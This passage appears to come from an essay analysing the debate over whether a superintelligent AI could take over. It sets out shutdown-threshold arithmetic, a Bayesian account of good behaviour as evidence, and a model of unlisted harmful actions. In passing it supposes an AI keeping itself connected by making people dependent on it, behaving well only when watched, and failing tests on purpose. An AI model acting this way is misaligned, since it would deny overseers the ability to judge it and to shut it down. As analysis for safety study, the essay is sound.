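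A simple calculation shows why this would make withdrawal harder. Suppose a system has probability p of being dangerous, in which case it would do harm H, and switching it off would cause a loss C. Switching it off is worthwhile on average if pH > C, or p > C/H. If H is 1,000 and C is 1, people should switch the system off once p passes 0.1%. Once they depend on it for power and food, C might be 100, which would raise the threshold to 10%. An agent that wanted to stay connected could therefore raise C by being useful and keep p low by behaving well. An agent with no such plan would also be useful and behave well, so neither is good evidence of danger.

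Barnett and colleagues think that people would have plenty of warning. They reject a sharp line between the time before AIs could take over and the time after, and compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. Systems would pass through many such intermediate stages, and people could observe problems and correct them, as they did with earlier language models. This is a strong reply if dangerous systems make visible mistakes while they are still weak, but it is less reassuring if people correct the mistakes they can see while others remain.

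### Whether "it will think of something" can be tested

If the answer to how an AI would defeat humanity is always that it will think of something, no objection to a particular plan can count against the claim. Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable for a related reason. If a theory predicts only what superintelligent systems will do, nobody can test it before those systems exist. The charge deserves an answer, although the three are not neutral, since they run an AI company and wrote their essay in reply to people who say that their work will destroy the world.

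Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the book's claim about what AIs will want. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, since its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since the coworker might be planning to poison everyone. Suppose someone thinks an AI has a 10% chance of being secretly hostile, and that a hostile AI would behave well in 99% of situations while a friendly one always would. One example of good behaviour lowers the probability of hostility only to 9.9%. Three hundred examples lower it to about 0.5%, if each was an independent chance for a hostile AI to misbehave. If a hostile AI can tell when people are watching, the examples are not independent, and three hundred of them may be little more informative than one. The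 two sides disagree mostly about whether the examples are independent and what probability to start with.

The claim about capability is easier to test, because predicting a result doesn't require predicting the moves. Anyone can forecast that a strong chess program will beat an amateur, and the forecast fails if the amateur wins. The claim that a superintelligence "will think of something" is untestable only if its defenders refuse to say what it could not do. The Arbital articles do rule out some outcomes, and would be refuted if a superintelligence won a game of logical tic-tac-toe against a competent person or made gold from lead by ordinary chemistry.

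Researchers could extend the chess experiments to less artificial contests by fixing a handicap or a set of restrictions, asking systems of increasing capability to overcome it, and recording how often they succeed. If useful unlisted actions are common and a capable agent can find them, better systems should overcome larger handicaps and tighter restrictions. If their success levelled off while their other abilities kept improving, that would support Hoel's view that the shortcuts aren't there. Chess programs can overcome larger handicaps than they once could. For decades, an extra rook was obviously enough for a master to beat any program, but it no longer is.

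The AI incidents of 2026 are weaker evidence of the same kind, because the agents seldom faced a prepared opponent. A system might also fail a test on purpose, which would make a restriction look stronger than it is. Experiments with existing systems also cannot settle what a far more capable one would do, just as titotal's nine wins over Stockfish did not settle what a better program could do without its queen.

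### Losing a guarantee and losing the conflict

It is easy to slide from the claim that people can't list an AI's options to the claim that they would lose. Suppose that people have a 95% chance of prevailing against every action on their list. Let e be the probability that the opponent finds a harmful action outside the list, and r the probability that people prevail anyway, because they have reserves, respond in time or can do without what they lost. Their overall chance is

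(1 − e) × 95% + e × r.

The results for high and low values of each are:

| Chance of a harmful unlisted action | Chance if people rarely recover (r = 10%) | Chance if they usually recover (r = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.5% | 94.5% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 90.5% |

95% is no longer a guaranteed minimum in any of the four cases, but defeat is likely in only one, where the opponent almost certainly finds something and people can rarely recover from it. A guarantee can also hold when defeat is likely. For example, a hider whose searcher can check nine places out of ten has a sound guarantee but will probably lose.

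Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put e close to 100% and r close to zero. Hoel's early essay implies that e is small or r is large, and Barnett and colleagues expect people to raise r by learning from weaker systems. According to a review in Lawfare, one of the questions the book does not settle is whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, most advocates of AI safety agree that a superintelligence could dominate the world but disagree about whether this would lead to extinction. Their agreement is a reason to take a low r seriously. The uncontainability argument alone doesn't establish a low r, because an agent can surprise people by being less competent than they are in most respects and odd in one.
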